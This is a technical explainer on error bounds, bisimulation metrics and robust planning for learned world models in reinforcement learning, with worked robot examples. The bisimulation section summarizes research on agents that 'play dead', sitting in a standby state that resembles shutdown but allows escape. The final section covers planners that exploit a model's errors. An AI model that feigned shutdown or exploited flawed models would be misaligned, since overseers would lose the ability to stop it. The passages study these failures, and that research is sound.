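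In a smooth example, a robot stands still on a long track and earns 0.1 per step for each metre of its position. With γ = 0.9, its value equals its position in metres, so K = 1. The model wrongly adds a drift of 0.01 metres per step, so W = 0.01. The bound is 0.9 × 1 × 0.01/0.1 = 0.09. The actual error is also 0.09, because the model's position is off by 0.01 metres after one step, 0.02 after two, and so on. Asadi and colleagues use a similar linear example to show that their own bound, for a fixed policy, is tight.

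The bound on the policy's loss depends on whether the model's value function or the true one is smooth. Zhou and colleagues show that if the optimal value in the model changes by at most K per unit of distance, the loss is at most 2γKW/(1−γ), or 0.18 with these numbers. If only the true value is that smooth, their bound is 2γKW/(1−γ)², or 1.8. This bound is larger because the planner optimizes the model's values, which can change steeply where the true values do not. Developers can at least inspect the model's value function, and the smaller bound requires only that function's constant.

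The smoothness of a fixed policy also matters. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a bound for deterministic transitions with an extra factor that grows as the policy's actions change more sharply from state to state.

Models can also be trained to be smooth. Asadi and colleagues limited the weights of neural-network models for Cart Pole and Pendulum, which limits how much one predicted step can increase the distance between two states. Intermediate limits led to the best policies.

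### What W has to include

W is a maximum, so the average error on test data can be far below it. Kara and Yüksel give an example in which the model's error goes to 0 for every fixed action as the model improves. But each version of the model is still badly wrong for some action, and the planner picks that action. The model keeps predicting a cost of 1.1 per step, while the lowest cost achievable in the real environment is about 1.42.

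If the world is random, a single prediction has a minimum error that training cannot remove. The stiff door leaves the robot at 1 metre with probability 0.8 and at 0 metres with probability 0.2. The Wasserstein distance from a single prediction to this distribution is the average distance from the prediction to the outcome. It is 0.32 metres for the usual regression prediction of 0.8 metres. Predicting 1 metre gives the lowest possible distance, 0.2 metres.

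An average next state can also leave out information the planner needs. Asadi and colleagues tested a grid world in which an agent has to avoid two randomly moving ghosts. A model that predicted the expected next state led to poor policies, because on average the ghosts don't move.

The bound's usefulness also depends on how distance between states is measured. In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues generated 100,000 random ten-state processes, each with a random model. Wasserstein error was closely correlated with value error when each state's reward was its position in the list, so that nearby states had similar rewards. With random rewards, it had no advantage over total variation or KL divergence.

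### When value jumps

Suppose a gripper can lift a cup only if it closes within 5 millimetres of the handle's centre. Otherwise it knocks the cup over. Lifting the cup has value 1 and failing has value 0. The model predicts that the gripper will close 4.99 millimetres from the centre, but it closes 5.01 millimetres away. An error of 0.02 millimetres in the predicted position therefore produces an error of 1 in the value.

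To cover these two positions, K would have to be at least 50 per millimetre. Positions closer to the edge require a larger K, so no finite K is enough, and the bound is infinite for every positive discount factor γ.

A jump can also make W large. Suppose the gripper closes and lifts in one step, and the model puts the edge at 5.02 millimetres instead of 5. Between 5 and 5.02, it predicts that the cup will rise 20 centimetres when in fact it falls over. W is then at least 0.2 metres, even though the model is right about almost every position. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) reports a similar error in a learned model, which predicted that a cube would attach to the arm after the gripper had missed it.

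Planning can make such errors more likely to matter. If the planner minimises the energy used to move the arm, its plan stops as soon as the model predicts that the gripper is within 5 millimetres, the limit for a successful grasp. The developer can add a margin by having the planner count a grasp as successful only within 3 millimetres. The plan then tolerates position errors of up to 2 millimetres, although the general bound is still infinite.

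Randomness in the arm smooths the jump but doesn't make the bound useful. If the stopping position varies with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, the chance of success changes by at most about 0.2 for each millimetre the aim shifts. K is then finite, but at γ = 0.9 the bound guarantees a value error below 0.1 only if W is below about 0.06 millimetres. A model that predicts a single next state can't get W below about 1.6 millimetres for this arm, because that is the average distance between the actual stopping position and the best single prediction.

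Kara and Yüksel prove that a jump in the dynamics can break value continuity even when the rewards are continuous. In their example, the state is a position between −1 and 1. From either end, it moves to one of the two ends at random. From anywhere else, it moves to 0 and stays there. At each step the agent sees the position and picks −1 or 1. Its loss is the squared distance between its pick and the position.

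If the process starts at an end, the agent can always match the position at zero cost. But if the model's jumps land slightly short of the ends, the model's position moves to 0 on the following step, and the agent incurs a cost of 1 at every step from then on. With γ = 0.9, the total cost in the model is about 8.1 however small the shortfall, while the true cost is 0. Discounting limits the harm when a model assigns a small probability to a wrong state, but here the model assigns probability 1 to a slightly wrong state.

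### What continuity conditions guarantee

Kara and Yüksel also give conditions that rule out this failure. Costs must be bounded and continuous, and the set of actions must be compact. In both the model and the world, nearby states and actions must lead to similar distributions of next states. As the model improves, its predictions must approach the true ones even when the state and action vary slightly. The model's optimal discounted value then converges to the true one. This result covers infinitely many states and deterministic predictions, but it doesn't determine how accurate a particular model must be.

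A policy that is optimal in the model can still fail in the world under these conditions. In another of the paper's examples, every action in the world leads to exactly position 1. The model's transitions from the starting position land slightly below 1, so a policy can be optimal from that start regardless of which action it takes at exactly 1. If it takes the action with the largest penalty there, it incurs a penalty of 3 at every step in the world, when it could have incurred none.

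Kara and Yüksel show that the failure does not occur if the policy is optimal in the model from every state, including those that the model never predicts. This matters for policies trained on imagined trajectories, which may not include those states. A planner that searches again from each observed state is less likely to fail this way, as long as it searches well from that state.

Zhou and colleagues add error rates and a bound for long-run average reward. The bound doesn't need matching supports, but it applies only if the state space is compact and each step shrinks distances in both the model and the world (L_T < 1). If rewards are also smooth, the error in the best average reward is at most L_R W/(1 − L_T).

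Suppose a damped arm halves its distance from its resting point at each step, and the model adds an error of 0.01 metres per step. The arm settles at 0 in the world and at 0.02 metres in the model. If the reward equals the position, the long-run error is 0.02, which equals the bound.

The condition excludes places where the agent could stay forever while a different long-run outcome is possible elsewhere. In the two-state chain with a false exit, the states stay the same distance apart in the real environment, so L_T = 1 and the bound doesn't apply. A robot in a locked room fails the condition for the same reason.

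### Distances between learned features

If a model predicts a vector of learned features, developers can measure W as the distance between the predicted vector and the encoding of the actual next observation. W means little by itself, because halving every feature halves W without improving the model. Halving the features also doubles K, so the bound stays the same only if K and W are measured on the same features.

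Scaling the features unevenly changes the bound. Suppose value depends only on the first of two features, K = 1, and the model's predictions are off by 0.01 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second. W is then about 0.5, and the bound is 4.5 at γ = 0.9. Dividing the second feature by 1,000 lowers W to about 0.01 and the bound to 0.09, although the model's predictions about the world are unchanged.

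Many planners also prefer the plan whose predicted end point is closest to the goal in feature space. Sommer and Schilling prove that even perfect prediction doesn't justify this. Suppose goal A is one unit from the current state along the first feature, and goal B is one unit away along the second. Multiplying the first feature by ten, and adjusting the transition function to match, makes A ten times as far away as B, while multiplying the second feature instead does the reverse.

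Both versions predict every transition exactly, but they rank the goals in opposite orders. The theorem holds for any two goals in linearly independent directions from the current state, and the ratio of the distances can be arbitrarily large. Prediction accuracy therefore can't show whether distance in feature space is a good planning objective.

In practice, scoring plans by a learned estimate of the steps remaining instead of by feature distance has had mixed results. In TwoRoom, an agent has to use a doorway to reach the other room, so a goal just behind the wall can be many steps away. Sommer and Schilling ran a standard search method on LeWorldModel with goals 100 steps away. It succeeded 13.3% of the time with feature distance and 73.0% with the learned estimate. With another model, PLDM, the rates were 52.0% with feature distance and 49.3% with the learned estimate. On a task that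 involved moving a robot arm precisely, the same search on LeWorldModel succeeded 80.3% of the time with feature distance and 63.3% with the learned estimate.

Ordinary distances also have to be the same in both directions, so they can't represent travel times that differ by direction. For example, a robot may be able to push a cup off a table in one step but have no way of putting it back.

Compression can hide errors. An encoder that gives every observation the same features allows perfect prediction, with W = 0. But states with different values are then 0 apart, so no finite K can bound the difference in their values.

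### Distances based on behaviour

A bisimulation metric avoids the choice of units by comparing what happens in two states. For a discounted MDP, one can define it by

d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ |R(s,a) − R(t,a)| + γ W_d(P(s,a), P(t,a)) ],

where R is the reward, P the distribution of next states, and W_d the Wasserstein distance computed with d itself. Two states are close if every action earns similar rewards in both and leads to states that are again close.

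The optimal values of two states differ by at most their bisimulation distance d(s, t), so K is at most 1 even if the dynamics jump. Stopping 4.99 or 5.01 millimetres from the handle's centre is nearly the same in millimetres, but the bisimulation distance between these positions is at least 1. A state with a wrongly drawn progress bar has distance 0 from the correct state if the error affects neither rewards nor later events. However, calculating d requires the true dynamics, and a metric calculated from the learned model inherits the model's errors.

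*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) uses a bisimulation metric to study whether an agent that shuts down in one environment also does so in a similar one. It represents shutdown by a set of safe states that the agent can't leave. If every policy within ε of optimal reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average, then in a sufficiently similar MDP, every policy within ε/2 of optimal takes fewer than N + 1 steps on average, provided that it doesn't "play dead".

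Playing dead means going to a state that closely resembles a safe state but allows escape. For example, a standby mode that the agent leaves once in a million steps is very close to a real shutdown under a discounted metric. An arbitrarily small change to the MDP can create such a state, and an agent that always returns to standby never shuts down for good. A model that treats standby as final omits the rare transition out of it.

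Without discounting, the metric itself can be discontinuous. This can happen in labelled Markov chains, which have no actions and give each state a label instead of a reward. The distance between two states is the lowest probability, over all ways of running the chain from both at once, that the two runs ever show different labels. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (2025) proves that a small change in the transition probabilities can't lower this distance by much but can raise it from 0 to 1.

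Two blue states that the process never leaves have distance 0. If a model wrongly gives one of them any nonzero chance of moving to a red state, the distance rises to 1. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with states that aren't equivalent, in which adding a transition with arbitrarily small probability raises the distance from 0.05 to 1.

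Fatmi and colleagues also determine when the jump can happen. If two states have distance 0, the distance is continuous exactly when one can pair their runs so that they reach the same state with probability 1. For example, suppose both blue states move to a shared third state with probability 0.5 at each step. If one of them then gets a 0.001 chance of turning red, the distance rises only to about 0.002, because the runs usually merge first. Their algorithm tests continuity for any pair of states in polynomial time, so developers can check states that seem equivalent before merging them.

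The conclusion of *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* leaves for future work what happens when changes preserve the set of possible transitions. Preserving that set can't guarantee continuity in every case. Two infinite series of fair coin tosses have distance 0 if they start with the same label. If one coin's probability of heads rises to 0.501, both outcomes remain possible for both coins, but the two series will differ at some point with probability 1, so their undiscounted distance becomes 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the distance would be only about 0.09.

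| Type of model | Usable distance | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities over a finite set of states | Total variation | A discount or deadline; for long-run goals, the same support and a known smallest probability |
| One predicted state, smooth dynamics | Wasserstein, in physical units | Finite K, a small error for every state and action, and either a discount or steps that shrink distances |
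| One predicted state, dynamics with jumps | Wasserstein, away from the jumps only | Plans keep a margin larger than the accumulated prediction error |
| One predicted vector of learned features | Wasserstein, in those features | As for smooth dynamics, with K in the same features; states with different values have different features |
| Any model whose true dynamics are well understood | Bisimulation metric | Accurate enough dynamics to calculate it, and a discount or a test of continuity |

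## Choose a set of possible dynamics and plan for the worst of them

Once a developer knows how wrong a model might be, the planner can take the possible error into account by solving a robust MDP, which means finding the policy with the best worst-case value. For discounted rewards, this value satisfies the robust Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s,a) + γ × min over P in U(s,a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′) ],

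where R is the reward, U(s,a) is the uncertainty set for state s and action a, and the sum runs over the next states s′. If every set contains a single distribution, this is the ordinary Bellman equation. As Grand-Clément shows, a planner can solve the robust version in the usual way, by starting from any guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

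Suppose a push takes a robot into the corridor, which has value 10, with probability 0.7 and leaves it in the room, which has value 6, with probability 0.3. The building also has a staircase, and a fall down it has value 0. According to the model, a push never causes a fall, so the expected value of the next state is 8.8.

Now let the uncertainty set contain every distribution within a total variation distance of 0.05 from the model's. The worst of these moves 0.05 of the probability from the best outcome to the worst state. This gives probabilities of 0.65 for the corridor, 0.3 for the room and 0.05 for a fall, with an expected value of 8.3. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the push is worth 7.47 instead of 7.92. If another action certainly leads to a state worth 8.5, and the developer has no doubt about this, that action is worth 7.65, so the robust planner chooses it while the ordinary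 planner still pushes.

### Independent sets

The robust Bellman equation assumes that the worst dynamics can be chosen separately for each state and action, an assumption called rectangularity. Without it, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be intractable. Grand-Clément shows this with a reduction from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a round trip through a network can visit every node exactly once. No known algorithm solves that problem efficiently in general.

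But independence also allows combinations that can't occur in the world. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, a robot repeatedly chooses between two corridors and then returns to the junction. The robot knows that one corridor leads to a charger, which gives a reward of 1, and the other to an empty room, but it doesn't know which is which. With γ = 0.9, always choosing correctly would earn about 4.7. A policy that picks a corridor at random the first time and then uses what it has seen earns about 4.3 on average. The best policy without memory earns about 2.4.

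If the two uncertainty sets are independent, they also allow both corridors to lead to empty rooms. The worst-case value is then 0 for every policy, so the planner has no reason to look for the charger. The same problem arises when one unknown quantity affects many states. A floor may be slippery everywhere or nowhere, but independent sets also allow it to be slippery only where the robot goes.

### A guarantee with a condition

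If the true dynamics lie in the uncertainty set, the policy's expected return is at least its robust value, because the robust value is its lowest expected return under any dynamics in the set. Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) state the guarantee with this condition in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*. They add that robust training can also help in environments outside the set, but no theorem guarantees a minimum expected return there.

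Grand-Clément points out that when the sets come from data, the guarantee holds with at least the probability that every set contains its true distribution. If a model has 1,000 state-action pairs and each pair's set independently contains the true distribution with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them do is only about 0.00004. To be 95% sure that all of them do, the developer can make each set wide enough to contain the true distribution with probability 0.99995.

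The guarantee is also only a lower bound. The policy may earn much more than its robust value, and another policy may earn more still. For example, a robot that never leaves its room can satisfy a guarantee of 0 even if it would earn more by leaving.

### Sets that can remove or add a transition

Whether an uncertainty set contains the true dynamics depends partly on which transitions it can remove from the model and which it can add. The worst case includes only changes that make the outcome worse. It removes false transitions that lead somewhere good and adds missing ones that lead somewhere bad, which corrects the two errors that make a planner overconfident. Robust planning doesn't correct excessive caution. If the model includes a fall down stairs that don't exist, the worst case makes that fall more likely.

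A KL ball of radius δ contains every distribution Q whose divergence from the model's distribution, KL(Q ‖ P̂), is at most δ. If the model assigns probability ε to a false transition, removing that transition creates a divergence of at least −ln(1−ε), the same amount it adds to the training loss. The ball therefore contains distributions without the false transition only if δ is at least this large. No distribution in the ball can include a transition that the model rules out, because the divergence would be infinite.

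This makes a KL ball very sensitive to the difference between a tiny probability and zero. If the model gives a fall a one-in-a-million chance, a KL ball of radius 0.05 can raise it to about 0.64%, but if the model gives it no chance, it stays at zero at any radius. A softmax model gives every outcome some probability, so a KL ball around its predictions can in principle cover any missing transition, but it can also make an impossible disaster look like a serious risk.

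A total variation ball of radius ρ includes distributions that remove any transition with probability up to ρ, and distributions that move up to ρ of the probability to any state. The name is also used for a smaller set. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, point out that earlier work on sample sizes used a definition that keeps every distribution within the model's support, which allows transitions to be removed but not added.

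The same radius can make a planner much more cautious under one distance than under another, which can change its decision. In the staircase example, the restricted ball allows only 0.05 of the probability to move from the corridor to the room, which lowers the expected value of the next state to 8.6. The push is then worth 7.74, more than the safe action's 7.65. A KL ball of the same radius lowers the expected value to about 8.2, so the planner takes the safe action, even though this set doesn't include a fall either.

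With intervals, the developer sets a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability. If the lower limit is zero, nature can remove the transition, as long as the other probabilities can sum to one within their limits. Nature can also add a transition that the model rules out if that transition's upper limit is above zero.

A Wasserstein ball limits how far probability moves as well as how much of it moves. A radius of 0.01 metres allows the whole distribution to shift by 1 centimetre, or 5% of the probability to move by 20 centimetres. The ball can therefore cover small position errors in a model that predicts a single next state, whereas a KL ball around such a prediction contains only the prediction itself. Grand-Clément and Kroer (2020), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs*, make a similar comparison for sets of distributions over transition probabilities.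 A Wasserstein ball around a finite sample includes continuous distributions, while KL balls leave out the relevant continuous distributions.

| Uncertainty set | Can it remove a false transition of probability ε? | Can it add a missing transition? |
|---|---|---|
| KL ball, radius δ | If δ is at least −ln(1−ε) | No |
| Total variation ball, radius ρ | If ρ is at least ε | Yes, with probability up to ρ, unless the definition forbids it |
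| Intervals | If the lower limit is 0 | If the upper limit is above 0 |
| Wasserstein ball, radius w | If w is at least ε times the distance to the true outcome | Yes, with probability up to w divided by the distance |
| Constant-support set around the model | No | No |

### The false exit again

These details determine the robust value in the two-state chain, where a false 0.001 chance that a locked door opens raises the long-run value from 0 to 1. If the developer allows any chance of opening from 0.0005 to 0.002, the worst case is 0.0005. The door still opens eventually with probability 1, so the robust long-run value is 1. If the interval runs from 0 to 0.002, the worst case is a locked door and the robust value is 0.

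Total variation and KL balls behave the same way. With a total variation ball, the robust value is 0 if the radius is at least 0.001 and 1 if it is smaller. For a KL ball, the threshold is about 0.0010005. At half that radius, the chance of opening in the worst case is about 0.0002, which only makes the robot wait longer. Robust planning moves the jump in the long-run value to the point where the set first includes a probability of zero, but doesn't remove it.

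Discounting reduces the difference. With γ = 0.99, the interval from 0.0005 to 0.002 gives a robust value of about 0.05, close to the true value of 0. With γ = 0.999, it gives 0.33, so the robust planner waits at the locked door and gets no reward, even if a safe option worth 0.3 is available.

An interval like this can easily come from a rule that sounds reasonable, such as "the model's probabilities may be wrong by a factor of two", because no relative error can turn a positive probability into zero. It is safer to set a lower limit above zero only for transitions that appear in reliable records or that known rules guarantee. Failed pushes can reduce the upper limit for the locked door, but the lower limit should remain zero.

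If the exit is real, waiting is worth 1 for the long-run goal, so a robust planner loses 0.7 by taking the safe option. If the exit is false, a planner that waits loses 0.3. An agent that maximized its expected payoff would wait if it thought the probability of a real exit was above 30%. The robust planner takes the safe option even at 99%, as long as its set includes dynamics in which the door is locked.

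### What constant support makes possible

*Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* develops methods for robust planning with long-run goals, such as average reward, undiscounted total reward and reaching a target at the lowest cost. Its main assumption is constant support, meaning that all the distributions in the set for a given state and action allow the same next states and can differ only in how likely each one is.

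The assumption ensures that a worst case exists. Suppose a robot should avoid opening the door to a stairwell. Each time it bumps into the door, the door opens with probability p and locks permanently with probability p², where p can be anything from 0 to 0.5. If p is positive, the door eventually opens with probability p/(p + p²), or 1/(1 + p). This probability gets arbitrarily close to 1 as p shrinks but drops to 0 at p = 0, so there is no worst value of p. The paper uses the same probabilities in its example and notes that making the set of dynamics convex doesn't solve the problem.

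With constant support, this kind of jump can't happen, because each policy's value changes continuously with nature's choices, much as in Chatterjee's same-support theorem. A continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a minimum. The paper shows that both the agent and nature then have optimal policies that are deterministic and depend only on the current state. It also makes no difference whether nature fixes the probabilities once or chooses them again at every step.

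Constant support also makes it easier to tell when a planner can stop calculating. Without discounting, repeated updates from a guess of zero approach the right value from below, but a small change between updates doesn't show that the estimate is close. Suppose the door opens with probability one in a billion per step. The long-run value is 1, but the first update raises the estimate for the room from 0 to only 0.000000001. A program that stops when values change by less than one in a million would then stop and return almost 0.

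A reliable algorithm therefore needs an upper estimate as well, so that the true value always lies between the two. But upper estimates can get stuck. Suppose a robot can walk between two rooms with no reward or penalty, and exiting the building from the second room earns 1 and ends the task. If the upper estimate for both rooms starts at 5, it stays at 5, because each room appears to lead to another room worth 5. The solution is to merge the two rooms into one state and delete the moves between them. Exiting is then the only option, and the estimate falls to 1.

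This merging is safe only if none of the possible dynamics separate the rooms. If the door between them could be locked, the first room might be worth 0 and the second 1. Under constant support, the rooms always stay connected. An implementation of the method, which computes both estimates, solved models with more than a million states in under a minute.

Constant support is a problem for learned models because it also rules out the error that matters most for long-run goals, which is being wrong about which transitions are possible. The distributions in the set must either all include the false exit or all exclude it, so the set cannot cover both a world in which the door is locked and one in which it opens. The developer has to decide which transitions are possible before planning starts, and the robust planner then plans as if that decision were correct.

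Intervals and total variation balls partly avoid this problem. They are polytopes, so they have finitely many corners. For total reward, there is always a worst case at one of the corners, so optimal policies exist even if some corners have fewer possible transitions than others. The paper provides algorithms with reliable accuracy estimates for maximizing total reward and for reaching a target at the lowest cost. The robot at the door can use the total-reward algorithm, since reaching the corridor amounts to earning a single reward of 1. For average reward, one can choose either a fast method without a reliable stopping rule or one that can require exponentially more memory.

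Software can bring the assumption back without anyone noticing. According to the paper, the interval methods in PRISM, a well-known program for checking probabilistic models, require constant support. A developer might meet this requirement by replacing a lower limit of 0 with one in a billion. The change looks negligible, but it raises the robust long-run value of the locked door from 0 to 1.

The paper's appendix also states, incorrectly, that KL balls always have constant support. They do only when the radius is small. If p is the smallest positive probability in the model's distribution, a ball of radius −ln(1−p) or more includes a distribution that gives zero probability to at least one transition the model considers possible.

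### The price of a large set

A developer who is unsure about the support could choose a large set to be safe. Suppose the model predicts that a robot can walk 100 steps without falling, and a fall ends the task. A total variation ball of radius 0.05 allows a 5% chance of falling at every step, so the worst-case probability of completing the walk is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. With no time limit, the worst-case probability of never falling is 0 under every policy, so the planner cannot use the robust value to choose a careful policy over a reckless one.

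The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the model has its largest possible error, in the most harmful direction, at every step. If 0.05 is a cautious limit based on limited data, the true errors are probably smaller at most states and don't all point towards a fall, but independent sets can't express this.

Total variation balls also shorten the planner's horizon. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, Lu and colleagues prove that over H steps the robust values of any two states differ by at most

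(1 − (1−ρ)^H) / ρ.

For ρ = 0.05, this is always below 20, even in a task of 1,000 steps, where an ordinary planner could assign a good and a bad starting state values that differ by nearly 1,000. In effect, the worst-case dynamics end the useful part of the task with probability ρ at each step, just as a discount factor of 1−ρ would. This can protect the planner from small false probabilities, but it also makes the planner largely ignore benefits that take much longer than 1/ρ steps to arrive.

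The worst-case chance of completing the 100-step walk stays above 95% only if the radius is about 0.0005 or less. Justifying a radius that small takes a lot of data, because showing with 95% confidence that a single unseen outcome has a probability below 0.0005 takes about 6,000 tries of the same action in the same state.

Shrinking the sets only where there is a good reason often takes less effort. Grand-Clément suggests adjusting the allowed error for each transition to the number of observations. Known rules can help even more. If only five of the 100 steps pass a staircase and the developer can rule out a fall at the others, the worst-case chance of completing the walk rises from 0.6% to 77%, even though the set still allows a 5% chance of falling at each of those five.

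### States that training never reaches

If the set is large, planning for its worst member can also require knowledge that the agent has no way of getting. Lu and colleagues study an agent that learns by acting in a training environment, such as a simulator. The agent has to find a policy that works well in the worst environment within a total variation ball around the training environment. They show that finding such a policy can be impossible even with two states.

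In their example, the agent earns 1 per step in a good state and 0 in a bad one. It starts in the good state, and in the simulator it always stays there. From the bad state, one of two actions leads back to the good state with a high probability p, and the other with a lower probability q. The simulator has two versions, which differ only in which action is better.

In the simulator, the agent never visits the bad state, so even a billion training episodes contain no information about which action is better there. But the total variation ball allows a chance ρ of falling into the bad state, and the robust value depends on what the agent does there. Suppose each episode has three steps, with ρ = 0.05, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1. Choosing the wrong action lowers the robust value by ρ(p − q), or 0.04 per episode. An agent that guesses loses 0.02 per episode on average, and this average does not fall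 with more training.

Lu and colleagues measure this with regret, the total shortfall in robust value over all training episodes. If an algorithm learns a good policy, its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes K. They extend the example to episodes of length H and prove that any algorithm has regret of at least order ρHK in one of the two versions. They attribute this to support shift, meaning that the worst-case environment reaches states that the training environment doesn't.

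A small positive probability of reaching the bad state in the simulator does not solve the problem. Lu and colleagues modify the example so that the good state leads to the bad one with probability 2^−H. All the states are then reachable, but for H = 30 the agent would see the bad state about once in a billion steps. Rare transitions cause the same difficulty for Chatterjee's bound.

The simplest remedy is to start some training episodes in the bad state. Lu and colleagues point out that the problem disappears if the learner can request a sample for any state and action, or if it has records that cover the states it may encounter later. Many simulators can start an episode in a chosen state, but a robot that learns in a real building can't always do so, for example when the state is halfway down a staircase.

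Training from the normal starting state can also work if the worst state has a robust value of zero, a condition Lu and colleagues call vanishing minimal value. It holds, for example, if there is a failure state that gives no reward and that the agent can't leave. The worst dynamics in the set then shift as much probability as the set allows to a state with value zero. The agent doesn't need to learn what to do there, because no action can earn any reward.

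Under this condition, the worst-case value of the next step equals 1−ρ times the worst case over a second set. Distributions in this second set can multiply the model's probabilities by at most 1/(1−ρ), so they can't add new outcomes. In the staircase example, the worst distribution in this set raises the probability of staying in the room from 0.3 to about 0.316. The expected value is then 8.74, which multiplied by 0.95 gives 8.3, the same result as before. The staircase now appears only as a discount, and the agent needs data only about the corridor and the room.

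Lu and colleagues also provide a learning algorithm for this case. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of episodes it needs is of order

min(H, 1/ρ) × H² × S × A / τ²,

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and τ is the allowed shortfall in robust value. For H = 100, a radius of 0.05 reduces this number by a factor of five compared with ordinary learning, because the worst case shortens the horizon to about 20 steps.

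The condition suits a robot that breaks when it falls, but not one that can get up again, if getting up takes skill and every state still offers some reward. Farhat and colleagues extend the negative result to several agents that learn together. In that setting, the unavoidable regret grows in proportion to K times the smaller of H and the number of joint actions. Ten agents with two actions each already have 1,024 joint actions.

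### How much data a KL set needs

KL balls avoid support shift because they can't add transitions. *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) uses this to design a learning algorithm that needs no failure state. But this relies on the assumption that nothing can happen in the real environment that can't happen in training. If that is wrong, the agent can learn the robust policy perfectly and still have no protection. The proven sample size for KL balls also contains the factor e^(2H²), which is about 10^87 for episodes of ten steps, so the theorem is far from a practical guarantee.

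KL balls also require more data when some transitions are rare. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (November 2026) give the most complete account so far of how much data is needed with discounted rewards, in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*. They assume the learner can request samples for any state and action in the training environment. The amount needed depends on the radius δ, the discount factor and p∧, the smallest positive transition probability in that environment.

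If δ is smaller than both p∧ and (1−γ)², robust planning needs about as much data as ordinary planning, with a sample count of the order of SA/((1−γ)³τ²). But a KL ball this small can't remove any transition, since removing even the rarest one requires a radius of −ln(1−p∧), which is slightly more than p∧. The ball is therefore a constant-support set, and a false exit in the training environment stays in every distribution it contains.

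Making the ball just large enough to remove the rarest transition needn't cost much more. For p∧ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the main factor in Wang and colleagues' upper bound rises from 1 to about 11. At larger radii, the dependence on rare events becomes unavoidable. For δ between 1−γ and ln(1/p∧), they prove that any algorithm may need a number of samples of order at least

δ² × S × A / (p∧ (1−γ)² τ²).

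If the rarest transition is a thousand times rarer and the other quantities stay fixed, this lower bound is a thousand times larger. A learner that estimates probabilities by counting has another reason to collect this much data. Until a rare transition appears in its records, the learner estimates that transition's probability as zero, and no KL ball around the estimate can include dynamics in which that transition can occur.

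Once δ reaches ln(1/p∧), which is about 6.9 for p∧ = 0.001, the set includes dynamics that put all the probability on the worst outcome the environment allows. All that matters then is which outcomes have nonzero probability. The number of samples needed is of order SA/p∧, roughly enough to see every possible transition. A planner with such a large set treats a one-in-a-thousand fall as certain, but it still ignores a fall that the model wrongly rules out.

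## Test whether the planner seeks out the model's errors

A model can have a low average prediction error and still lead its planner to choose a poor plan. Developers usually measure the average on recorded actions, but the agent's loss depends on the model's error on the plans the planner compares, especially the one it chooses. The planner chooses a plan because its predicted reward is high, and that reward can be high because the prediction is wrong.

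Suppose a planner compares 1,000 routes through a building. In the model, each route has an independent 0.1% chance of containing a false shortcut, such as a gap in a solid wall, that makes it look better than any route without one. The chance that at least one route contains a false shortcut is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%, and the planner picks such a route whenever one exists. The model is therefore wrong on about 0.1% of the routes the planner compares but on about 63% of the routes it picks.

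A developer who checks 100 of these routes at random has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. Following the planner's choice in 100 separate problems would instead reveal about 63 false shortcuts. Searching more routes increases the risk, and with 10,000 routes the planner almost always finds a false shortcut. With 1,000 routes, the risk stays below 5% only if no more than about one route in 20,000 contains a false shortcut.

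A real planner's candidate action sequences aren't independent. Many planners use the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples a few hundred sequences, keeps the best few, samples new ones similar to those, and repeats. If one sequence uses a false shortcut, later rounds produce many more like it.

Ordinary noise causes a milder version of the same problem, called the optimizer's curse. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The plan with the highest estimate looks better than it is by about 3.2σ on average, compared with 1.5σ for ten plans and 4.9σ for a million. This overestimate grows slowly as the planner searches more plans, whereas the chance of finding a rare, large error rises almost in proportion to the number of plans until it is close to 1.

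In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a general bound for a fixed list of N candidates. If the errors have tails about as thin as a normal distribution's and are unrelated to the plans' real costs, the chosen plan's real cost exceeds the best candidate's by at most 2σ√(2 ln N) on average. σ measures only the part of the error that differs between plans, because an error shared by all plans doesn't change their order. CEM violates the fixed-list assumption because it uses the model's predictions to choose new candidates.

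Some exploitation is unavoidable. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) call a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the world. They prove that in discounted problems with finitely many states and actions, a model must either rank every policy exactly as the world does or reverse at least one pair, unless all policies have the same value. The result also holds among nearly optimal policies alone.

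The theorem doesn't show how large the reversal is or whether a planner will find it, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also calculate a safe horizon from Lobel and Parr's bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's total variation error is at most 0.001, no pair can be reversed by more than one unit of reward in both the model and the world, as long as the effective horizon is below about 32 steps. If the error limit is 100 times smaller, the safe horizon rises to about 317 steps. Experiments are needed to show whether planners find large reversals.

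### Fireballs that vanish

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a scenario from the video game VizDoom. The agent must dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

The system had three parts. One network compressed each frame into a short code. A second, trained on recordings of random play, predicted a probability distribution over the next code and whether the agent would die. A small controller chose the moves. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the controller to survive as long as possible in the game that the second network generated. Ha and Schmidhuber then tested the controller in the real game.

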